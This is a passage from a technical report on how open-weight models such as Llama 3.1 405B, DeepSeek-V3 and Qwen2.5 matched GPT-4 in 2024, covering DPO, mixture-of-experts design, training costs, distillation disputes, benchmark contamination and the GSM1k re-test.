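4. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Meta trained the base model to reproduce these selected answers, together with other examples. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, except that only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss.
5. **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** Meta trained the resulting model on the newest pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

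Meta also averaged the weights of models produced by different versions of the same training stage. The improved model then wrote the answers for the next round, and the annotators moved on to harder prompts.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Meta had used for Llama 2-Chat, is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reinforcement learning and train on the preference pairs directly. Their loss is:

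L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning.
- The logarithm of each ratio is positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
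- β sets how strongly the loss responds to such changes. A low β lets the model move further from the reference copy.
- σ turns the difference between the two terms into the probability of the human choice, and E is the average over all pairs.

The formula follows from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward r while staying close to the reference model. The best possible model for that goal gives each answer the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

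r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels it out. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss from step 2 produces the DPO loss. The language model replaces the reward model, and training has the greatest effect on pairs that the language model still ranks wrongly.

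At the start, the model and the reference copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted probability of the human choice is 50%. Because Meta set β to 0.1, the two log ratios must differ by 22 for that probability to reach 90%. That is a factor of more than three billion, but it accumulates over a whole answer. Answers in Meta's preference data averaged 284 tokens, and at that length the model only has to make each token of the preferred answer about 4% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 4% less likely.

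Meta made two changes to the preference-training loss. The loss depends only on the difference between its terms for the preferred and rejected answers, so training can reduce it while making even the preferred answer less likely. Meta therefore added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable. It also excluded from the loss the special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends. Both answers contain these tokens, so the loss had pushed their probability up and down at once, and some models repeated themselves or stopped mid-answer.

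Rafailov and colleagues had tested direct preference optimization (DPO) on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For Llama 3 in April, Meta combined DPO with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For Llama 3.1 in July, it dropped proximal policy optimization after finding that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

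### Synthetic data

According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), models generated "the vast majority" of the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The 8B and 70B models improved when trained on a larger model's output, a form of distillation, but simply training the 405B on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse.

Meta solved this by checking the answers with something other than the model's own judgement. For programming, it showed Llama 3 random pieces of code and asked it to invent problems based on them, solve those problems and write tests for the solutions. Software checked the syntax and ran the tests. If a solution failed, the model received the error message and could revise either the code or the test. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after such corrections. Meta kept only the exchanges that passed every check, about a million. Translations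 of code from common programming languages into rarer ones, along with explanations of existing code, brought the total to more than 2.7 million synthetic programming examples.

Meta applied the same principle to mathematics. Llama 3 generated several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and Meta discarded those with a wrong final answer. It also used reward models to remove solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps.

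Meta could therefore improve its largest model without a better model to learn from, at least in subjects where a computer can check the result. With Llama 3.1, Meta also changed its licence to let developers use the models' outputs to improve other models.

### The scores Meta reported

The table gives Meta's results for the post-trained Llama 3.1 models and three closed ones. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month before the 405B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. "Step by step" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

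| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (5-shot) | 83.6 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MMLU (step by step) | 86.0 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| IFEval | 87.5 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
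| MATH | 68.0 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA | 46.7 | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Some differences in the table are too small to be meaningful. Meta calculates the 95% margin of error for a score S on a test with N questions as 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N). For the 405B model, this is about one point on GSM8K and MATH but 4.8 points on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. The four largest models score too close to each other on HumanEval to rank. A gap of two or three points on GPQA is not meaningful either, because the test has only a few hundred questions.

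Test questions in the training data could also have raised the scores. Meta looked for benchmark questions that shared sequences of eight tokens with its pre-training text and estimated how much the overlap helped. It flagged 41% of GSM8K, with an estimated gain of 1.3 points for the 405B model, and 1% of MATH, with no estimated gain. For MMLU, MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, the method flagged so many questions that Meta could not estimate the gain. Meta removed only exact copies of test prompts from the post-training data, so reworded versions could have remained. About 8% of its fine-tuning examples were "exam-like".

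Post-training raised some of these scores a lot. The 405B base model scored 85.2% on MMLU, 53.8% on MATH and 61.0% on HumanEval. The post-trained model scored 2 points higher on MMLU, 20 higher on MATH and 28 higher on HumanEval, although Meta used somewhat different prompts for the two models. OpenAI's finding that post-training adds little to exam performance seems to hold for multiple-choice knowledge questions but not for mathematics or programming.

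Meta compared the base 405B model with OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on MMLU (86.4% to 85.2%), GSM8K (92.0% to 89.0%) and HumanEval (67.0% to 61.0%, which is within the margin of error). The base 405B was clearly ahead only on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage of text. After post-training, the 405B beat the March 2023 scores on all five of the tests that defined GPT-4's level, by less than one point on MMLU but by 21 points on MATH and 15 on GPQA.

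The 70B model did almost as well by this standard. It beat the original GPT-4 on all five tests except MMLU, and it beat GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) on six of the eight rows in the table. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which just fits on two H100 chips. The 405B model needs 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 available on a server with eight H100s, so Meta also released a version that uses one byte per parameter.

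Meta's announcement called the 405B the first "frontier-level" open-source model, while its paper described it as close to the state of the art. The benchmark results fit the paper's description better. The 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) on every test in Meta's results table, by more than eight points on MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, though people who compared the two models' answers for Meta rated them about equal. It roughly tied with GPT-4o, which was clearly ahead on MATH and 5-shot MMLU but within a point or so on most other tests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 405B won on MATH and tied on GSM8K and IFEval, but it lost by almost four points on MMLU-Pro and by eight on GPQA, which have the hardest academic questions in the table.

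## Other open-weight releases of 2024, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others

Meta reached GPT-4's level by training a very large dense model, probably with more compute than OpenAI had used. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got similar results in 2024 with far less compute. DeepSeek redesigned the network so that each token needs less computation and memory, while Alibaba kept a conventional design for its largest models and worked mainly on the training data.

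| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | – | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 | 21 | – | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 72 | 72 | 7 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 72 | 72 | 18 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
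| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |

The compute figures for GPT-4 and DeepSeek's models are Epoch AI's estimates, and the figures for Alibaba's models are calculated with the 6ND rule. By these figures, DeepSeek trained V2 with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute and V3 with about a sixth. The GPT-4 figure is very uncertain, so Llama 3.1 405B is a more reliable comparison. DeepSeek trained V3 with an eleventh of the compute Meta used for that model, and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 72B with a fifth.

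### Scores next to GPT-4

For its V3 report, DeepSeek (2024) tested its own post-trained models and several rivals under the same setup. The table below combines those results with the Qwen2 72B scores from *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and the scores for the original GPT-4. DeepSeek used subsets of GPQA and MATH, so small differences between the columns mean little.

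| Test | GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 | Qwen2 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 78.2 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 87.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | – | 58.5 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 75.9 | 72.6 |
| GPQA | 35.7 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 59.1 | 49.9 |
| MATH | 52.9 | 56.3 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 74.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 50 | – | 48.1 | 81.2 | 69.3 | 85.5 | 80.4 |

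Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from the original GPT-4 (March 2023), and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the newer model wins. The original GPT-4 scores 50 by definition.

DeepSeek-V2 had about the same strengths as Mixtral 8x22B. It matched the original GPT-4 on graduate-level science and competition mathematics but was eight points behind in general knowledge. Qwen2 72B narrowed the knowledge gap to four points, and the judge rated its answers about as good as GPT-4's. Qwen2.5 72B was within about a point of GPT-4 on MMLU and far ahead on the other tests. By December, DeepSeek-V3 was ahead of GPT-4o (May 2024) on all five tests, although the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat it by six points on GPQA.

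Yang and colleagues also had one professional annotator in each of ten languages grade answers from 1 to 5. Qwen2 72B averaged 3.93, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) 3.98 and GPT-4o 4.09. With only one annotator per language, the 0.05 gap between Qwen2 72B and GPT-4 Turbo is too small to show which is better.

The Qwen2 Technical Report flags test questions that share a run of 13 tokens with the model's training data, including 32% of MATH and 75% of HumanEval. It attributes most of these matches to common formulas and code snippets rather than copied questions. Qwen2 72B scored 74.6% on the unflagged MATH questions, compared with 69.0% on the full test. Copied questions therefore don't seem to have inflated its MATH score, though a search for exact matches would miss reworded ones.

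### Compressing the attention cache

The first of DeepSeek's two main savings is in the attention step. For each token, a layer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to add up the earlier tokens' values. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

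The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads in each of its 61 layers, and each key or value has 128 numbers. Standard multi-head attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which it introduced with V2, needs to store only 576:

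1. The layer multiplies the token's list h, which has 7,168 numbers, by a matrix that shrinks it to a list c of 512 numbers: c = W_D · h.
2. It calculates one extra key of 64 numbers, which carries the token's position and serves all the heads.
3. The software stores c and the position key, and nothing else.
4. When a later token refers back to this one, two further matrices expand c into keys and values for all 128 heads: k = W_K · c and v = W_V · c.

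Pre-training adjusts these matrices along with all the other weights, so the compressed lists tend to keep the information most useful for prediction. According to DeepSeek, the model performs about as well as it would with ordinary attention.

At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens would take up 512 gigabytes with the ordinary design and 9 gigabytes with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's advantage over rival models is smaller, because other developers had found a simpler way to save memory. In the comparable Qwen2 72B, groups of eight heads share one set of keys and values, and the same text needs about 42 gigabytes. DeepSeek's cache is a little over a fifth of that size. A smaller cache mainly benefits whoever runs the model, since it lets one server handle more users or longer texts.

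### Many small experts and a shared one

The second saving comes from a different kind of mixture of experts. Mixtral has eight large experts per layer and uses two for each token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argued that designs with so few experts waste parameters. Each expert receives such varied tokens that it has to store unrelated knowledge, and several experts end up storing the same common knowledge.

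To address the mixed knowledge, they split each expert into smaller ones and used proportionally more of them, which leaves the amount of computation unchanged. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations, while one that picks 8 of 64 experts, each a quarter of the size, has 4.4 billion. To avoid the duplication, they set aside some experts to process every token, so that the others don't have to store knowledge used for all tokens.

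A layer of DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert and 256 others. If u is the list of numbers that reaches the experts, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The router compares u with a list eᵢ for each of the 256 experts and gives the expert a score between 0 and 1: sᵢ = σ(u · eᵢ), where σ is the logistic function.
2. It keeps the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum, which produces weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
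3. The shared expert and the eight chosen ones process u, and the layer adds the results to u itself.

In one line:

y = u + E_shared(u) + Σᵢ gᵢ · Eᵢ(u)

Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 has about 44 million parameters, a quarter as many as an expert in Mixtral 8x7B. All but the first three layers send each token to only some of their experts, so a token passes through 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, compared with 28% for Mixtral.

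If a router keeps picking the same few experts, the rest get little training and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small positive or negative bias that affects only whether the router picks it. After each training step, the software lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a trial with a 229-billion-parameter model, the change raised the GSM8K score from 70.7% to 74.5% and HumanEval from 40.2% to 46.3%, while MMLU fell by a point.

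Dai and colleagues also trained a mixture of experts and a dense model on the same text, a comparison that Mistral had not published for Mixtral. Their 16-billion-parameter mixture performed about as well as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model with 40% of the computation. In a preliminary test at a larger scale, a 145-billion-parameter mixture matched a dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation. The design, rather than the data, thus seems to cut computation by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5.

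### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the input length to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |

DeepSeek said the total leaves out earlier research and test runs on network designs, algorithms and data. Because it counts only the rental of chips by the hour, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster of 2,048 chips. It probably also leaves out the cost of developing R1, a separate reasoning model that generated many of V3's post-training examples. These omissions matter because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*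 (2026). The $5.6 million is the price of the final run, and a company starting from nothing could not have built V3 for that amount.

The figure is still useful for comparing final training runs. At Meta's reported speed, Llama 3.1 405B needed about 26 million chip-hours, which would cost $53 million at the same rent. DeepSeek's tenfold saving came from needing fewer operations for each token, not from running its chips faster. Its reported hours imply about 340 trillion useful operations a second per chip, somewhat fewer than Meta's 400 trillion, even though DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

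### Dense models from Alibaba and others

Between June and September 2024, Alibaba raised the scores of its 72B base model from 37.9% to 45.9% on GPQA and from about 51% to 62.1% on MATH. The new version had the same number of parameters as the old one and almost the same design.

According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba increased its training text from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. While developing Qwen2, Yang and colleagues had loosened their quality filter to get 12 trillion tokens, but the resulting model was not significantly better than one trained on 7 trillion. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba added text from its specialized mathematics and programming models, used Qwen2 72B to generate more examples, and cut back on online shopping, social media and entertainment pages.

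Post-training changed too. After direct preference optimization, Alibaba used group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and a reward model gives each a score r. Each answer then gets an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, those two have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Older methods train a second network, typically as large as the model, to estimate how good an average answer would be. This method uses the group's average reward instead.

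The Qwen team reported that its Qwen2.5 72B base model performed comparably to Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek, which competes with both Alibaba and Meta, largely confirmed this when it tested the two base models under the same conditions. Qwen scored 85.0% on MMLU and Llama 84.4%, and Qwen led on MATH by five points. But on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, Qwen scored 71.9% and Llama 82.7%. The imbalance between mathematics and general knowledge was greater in smaller Qwen models. The 7B version reached 75.5% on MATH and 36.4% on GPQA, both above the original GPT-4, but its base model scored only 74.2% on MMLU. Targeted training evidently improved mathematics scores much more than general knowledge.

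Other companies released dense models in 2024. Cohere's Command R+ has 104 billion parameters, Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is almost as large as Meta's biggest model. Google's Gemma 2 27B is much smaller. In the Qwen Team's comparison tables, Gemma 2 27B won 57.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons with GPT-4 (March 2023) and scored 54.4% on MATH, slightly above GPT-4's 52.9%. It was 11 points behind GPT-4 in general knowledge.

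### How much came from distilling closed models

Some of this progress may have come from distillation, which here means training a model on answers collected from a closed model. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could do this, although OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to build competitors. The evidence on how much distillation helps has shifted since 2023.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested imitation of ChatGPT by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of its conversations, mostly ones that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models compared less well with ChatGPT on tests of knowledge and programming. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 7B model's score fell from 17% to 10% after the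 training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and frequent use of lists, but not its knowledge.

Two other results in that study are more favourable to imitation. When the researchers trained the 7B model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 22%, so imitation did work for a narrow skill. Larger base models also improved results far more than extra imitation data did, and the researchers concluded that a developer with an equally strong base model could easily copy a rival's behaviour. DeepSeek and Alibaba had strong base models by 2024, so the study's negative result is weak evidence about what distillation could do for them.

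In April 2026, Epoch AI gave a more favourable estimate, judging that distillation could let a developer approach the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Part of its evidence comes from smaller Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. This training improved their scores by as much as several times more pre-training compute would have on GPQA, and orders of magnitude more on MATH. Epoch AI called the evidence patchy and noted that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, especially at recalling facts.

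The US government makes a much stronger claim. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They accuse the companies of extracting billions of tokens from models such as Claude and GPT, partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They say DeepSeek used such campaigns to train V3 and R1, and that Alibaba used them to improve Qwen.

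DeepSeek says instead that an internal version of R1 wrote V3's reasoning examples, and that an earlier DeepSeek model wrote answers for other tasks, which people then checked. When DeepSeek tested the R1 examples by adding them to the training of DeepSeek-V2.5, the model's score on the MATH subset rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers became twice as long. Distillation clearly helped V3, but the dispute is over whether the original teacher was DeepSeek's model or an American one. Alibaba likewise names Qwen models as the source of synthetic data in its reports.

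Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from American models had become common in Chinese industry. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. In another example, Shanghai researchers trained Qwen2.5 72B on answers from OpenAI's o1, but they did this after Alibaba had released the model, so it is less relevant to the catch-up with GPT-4.

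An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks with the US in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. All these accounts come from people with a stake in the answer or from anonymous sources.

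Judging by the dates, distillation was probably one factor among several. The agencies trace the extraction back to "at least late 2024", after the releases of DeepSeek-V2, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 405B. Earlier distillation is possible, and some ChatGPT text probably entered every developer's training data from the web. But Meta had enough compute to match GPT-4 without distilling a closed model, and it said it used its own models to write synthetic data.

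It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek-V3 relied on distillation. Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as much compute to train, and V3's small experts can explain a factor of about three. Better data and training methods could explain the remaining factor of three or four, but Epoch AI considers a gain of that size possible from distillation too. The evidence from factual recall is also mixed. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English, V3 scored 24.9% and GPT-4o 38.2%, which fits the weak recall typical of distilled models. On a Chinese version of the test, however, V3 scored 64.8% and GPT-4o 59.3%. DeepSeek attributes the difference to devoting more of V3's training to Chinese knowledge.

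## Independent tests of whether the scores held up

Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba chose the tests and prompts used to score their own models, and sometimes copied the scores they listed for rivals. Outsiders have checked the results by running open-weight and closed models through the same procedure, or by writing new questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

### The same procedure for every model

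In their HELM rerun of MMLU, Mai and Liang gave nearly every model the same prompts. Developers' own comparisons had been less consistent. Google, for example, compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0%, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, with GPT-4's ordinary 5-shot score. With 5-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

Llama 3 70B scored 79.3% in the rerun, almost exactly what Meta had reported. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 led it by three points instead of seven, though the test format may have lowered GPT-4's score.

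Llama 3.1 405B came out too late for that comparison, but Epoch AI has tested it on MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) and GPQA Diamond (198 of the GPQA questions). The table also includes the MMLU scores that Epoch AI lists.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 23 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41 | 51 | 49 | 54 |
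| MMLU | 79 | 85 | 84 | 87 |

On MATH Level 5, the 405B tied with both closed models and scored more than twice as high as Llama 3 70B. Model size probably explains only part of that improvement, because Meta also improved its post-training between April and July. On GPQA, Meta had found Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight points ahead of the 405B, while Epoch AI found a three-point lead. With 198 questions, the margin of error is about seven points, so the size of Claude's lead remains uncertain.

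The MMLU scores are less reliable. Epoch AI runs MATH Level 5 eight times per model and GPQA Diamond 16 times, always with the same software, but it collects MMLU and GSM8K scores from other sources. Most of the MMLU scores and about 70% of the GSM8K scores come from the models' developers, who included different numbers of solved examples in their prompts. Any history of the gap between open-weight and closed models that uses these two tests depends heavily on self-reported results.

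Cloutier and colleagues got a less favourable result for the 405B when they reran models from 2023 and 2024 in August 2026. They ran the open-weight models with the software and settings of the time, and requested fixed versions of the closed models. On their average of GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, the 405B scored 86.0, DeepSeek-V3 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. By this measure, open-weight models did not catch up with GPT-4o until December 2024.

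That gap is hard to reconcile with Meta's results, in which the 405B was within about a point of GPT-4o on GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. An average deficit of 9.5 points across four tests is 38 points in total. If the 405B did as well on TriviaQA as its base model, which scored 82.7% in DeepSeek's tests, TriviaQA could account for at most about 17 of those points, leaving a deficit of at least 20 across the other three tests. Different prompts or a fault in running the model could explain this.

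Cloutier and colleagues also say that open-weight models did not close the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo until the 405B. This is doubtful, because they leave out Llama 3 70B, which came out between Mixtral 8x7B and the 405B. It scored 79.3% in the HELM rerun, well above the 70.0% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-3.5.

The 405B had mixed results on tests of professional work. *Meta Llama 3.1 405B Instruct Turbo*, a results page from the testing company Vals AI, ranks it first of 25 models on contract law and fourth of 24 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. It ranked only ninth of 25 on tax questions and 13th of 26 on corporate finance. Vals AI tested a version compressed to one byte per parameter, with a reduced input length, which may have lowered some of these scores.

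### Near-maximum scores

Two models are hard to compare on a test if both answer almost every question correctly. In Meta's results, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored between 94.2% and 96.8% on GSM8K. Their scores on GPQA spanned 18 points.

Small differences between scores near the maximum can still matter. Of the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test, GPT-4 Turbo got about 77 wrong and the 405B about 42, which is a large difference in reliability but only 2.6 percentage points. Smaller differences, such as the 405B's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4o, are within the margin of error of about one point.

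MMLU has the same problem. The highest MMLU score that Epoch AI lists for any model is 88%, only three points above the 405B's. On GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the best models now score 97% and 98%, nearly twice the 405B's scores. Judged by MMLU alone, the 405B would seem almost as capable as the best models of 2026. The MMLU record is probably also low because developers and testers moved on to harder tests.

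The original GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K in March 2023, already close to the top of both tests. A rival could match those scores without being equally capable, and even a much better model could score only slightly higher. By 2024, testers were moving to other tasks. *Eureka* (2024), Microsoft's evaluation framework, tests language models on following instructions, answering questions about long texts and retrieving information under several constraints.

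### How contamination inflates a score

Benchmark questions are usually on the internet, and so are many of their solutions. If a solution appears often enough in a model's training data, the model may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar problem.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that tested models on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The models did far worse on problems published after their training data ended. On older problems, their success depended strongly on how often the problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

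A simple formula shows the effect on a score. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the questions and always gets those right. If it would solve a share a of the questions without any memorization, its score S is:

S = a + m(1 − a)

The same amount of contamination raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. If a model can solve 70% of the questions without memorization, memorizing 20% of them raises its score six points, to 76%. A model that can solve 95% gains only one point, because it would have answered most of the memorized questions correctly anyway.

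Meta estimated that overlap with the pre-training text added 1.3 points to the 405B's GSM8K score. It calculated this by subtracting the model's score on the questions not flagged for overlap from its score on the whole test. This method can overestimate the effect of contamination if the flagged questions are easier for another reason, such as standard wording. It can also underestimate the effect, since the search for overlap misses paraphrases and translations.

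### GSM1k

New questions avoid these problems if they are as hard as the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test for GSM8K. Scale AI, the data company where the researchers work, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the questions without help from a language model.

They matched the new test, GSM1k, to the old one in several steps:

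1. They estimated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem from the number of calculations in its solution.
2. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and asked for a new problem with the same number of steps. The mix of difficulties they requested followed the mix in GSM8K.
3. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 also passed a final quality check.
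4. They removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models find large numbers harder. This left 1,205.

People could hardly tell problems in the new test, GSM1k, from those in GSM8K. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

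Zhang and colleagues then ran the models on both tests with the same prompt format. The table shows some of the results. All the Llama 3 and Mixtral entries are instruct models, and Mistral Large is the closed first version, not the open-weight Mistral Large 2.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 89.8 | 89.5 | −0.3 |
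| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.0 | 63.0 | −3.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |

Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, had the largest drop, at eight points. Almost every model from Mistral and from Microsoft's Phi family did worse on the new questions, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed little or no decline. Among the Llama models, Llama 2 70B lost less than a point and Llama 3 8B lost six.

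Some of these changes could be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between the two tests is about two points for a model that scores 90% and nearly four for one that scores 65%. Llama 3 8B's fall is well outside that range, but the Mixtral models' falls are not. The evidence against Mistral is the pattern across its models. An accidental difference in difficulty between the tests is unlikely to explain the falls, because it would have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models too.

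The contamination formula may explain why Llama 3 8B lost so much more than Llama 3 70B. If the GSM1k score reflects a model's real ability, the 8B model's result would be consistent with having memorized 20% of GSM8K. Memorizing the same share would add two points to the 70B model's score, which is close to the 1.4 points it lost on the new questions. Both models could therefore have memorized a similar share of the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and think it unlikely that the company kept only that model's training data clean.

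To test for memorization directly, they measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test, as an average per character:

(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. A model trained on the test should assign its text a higher probability. Models that assigned it a higher probability also tended to lose more points on GSM1k, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.36.

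The base and instruct versions of Mixtral 8x22B were at opposite extremes on this measure but had lost similar numbers of points, so memorization was probably not the only cause. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, by training it on similar problems or keeping whichever version scores best.

Results on GSM1k weaken some claims of parity with GPT-4. Llama 3 70B tied with GPT-4 (June 2023) on the old questions but was 2.3 points behind on the new ones. Mixtral 8x22B trailed GPT-4 by about four points on the old questions and eight on the new ones. Even so, Llama 3 70B answered 90% of the new questions correctly, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it had clearly learned to solve problems of this kind. Zhang and colleagues finished testing models through APIs on 10 July 2024, two weeks before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

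### LiveBench

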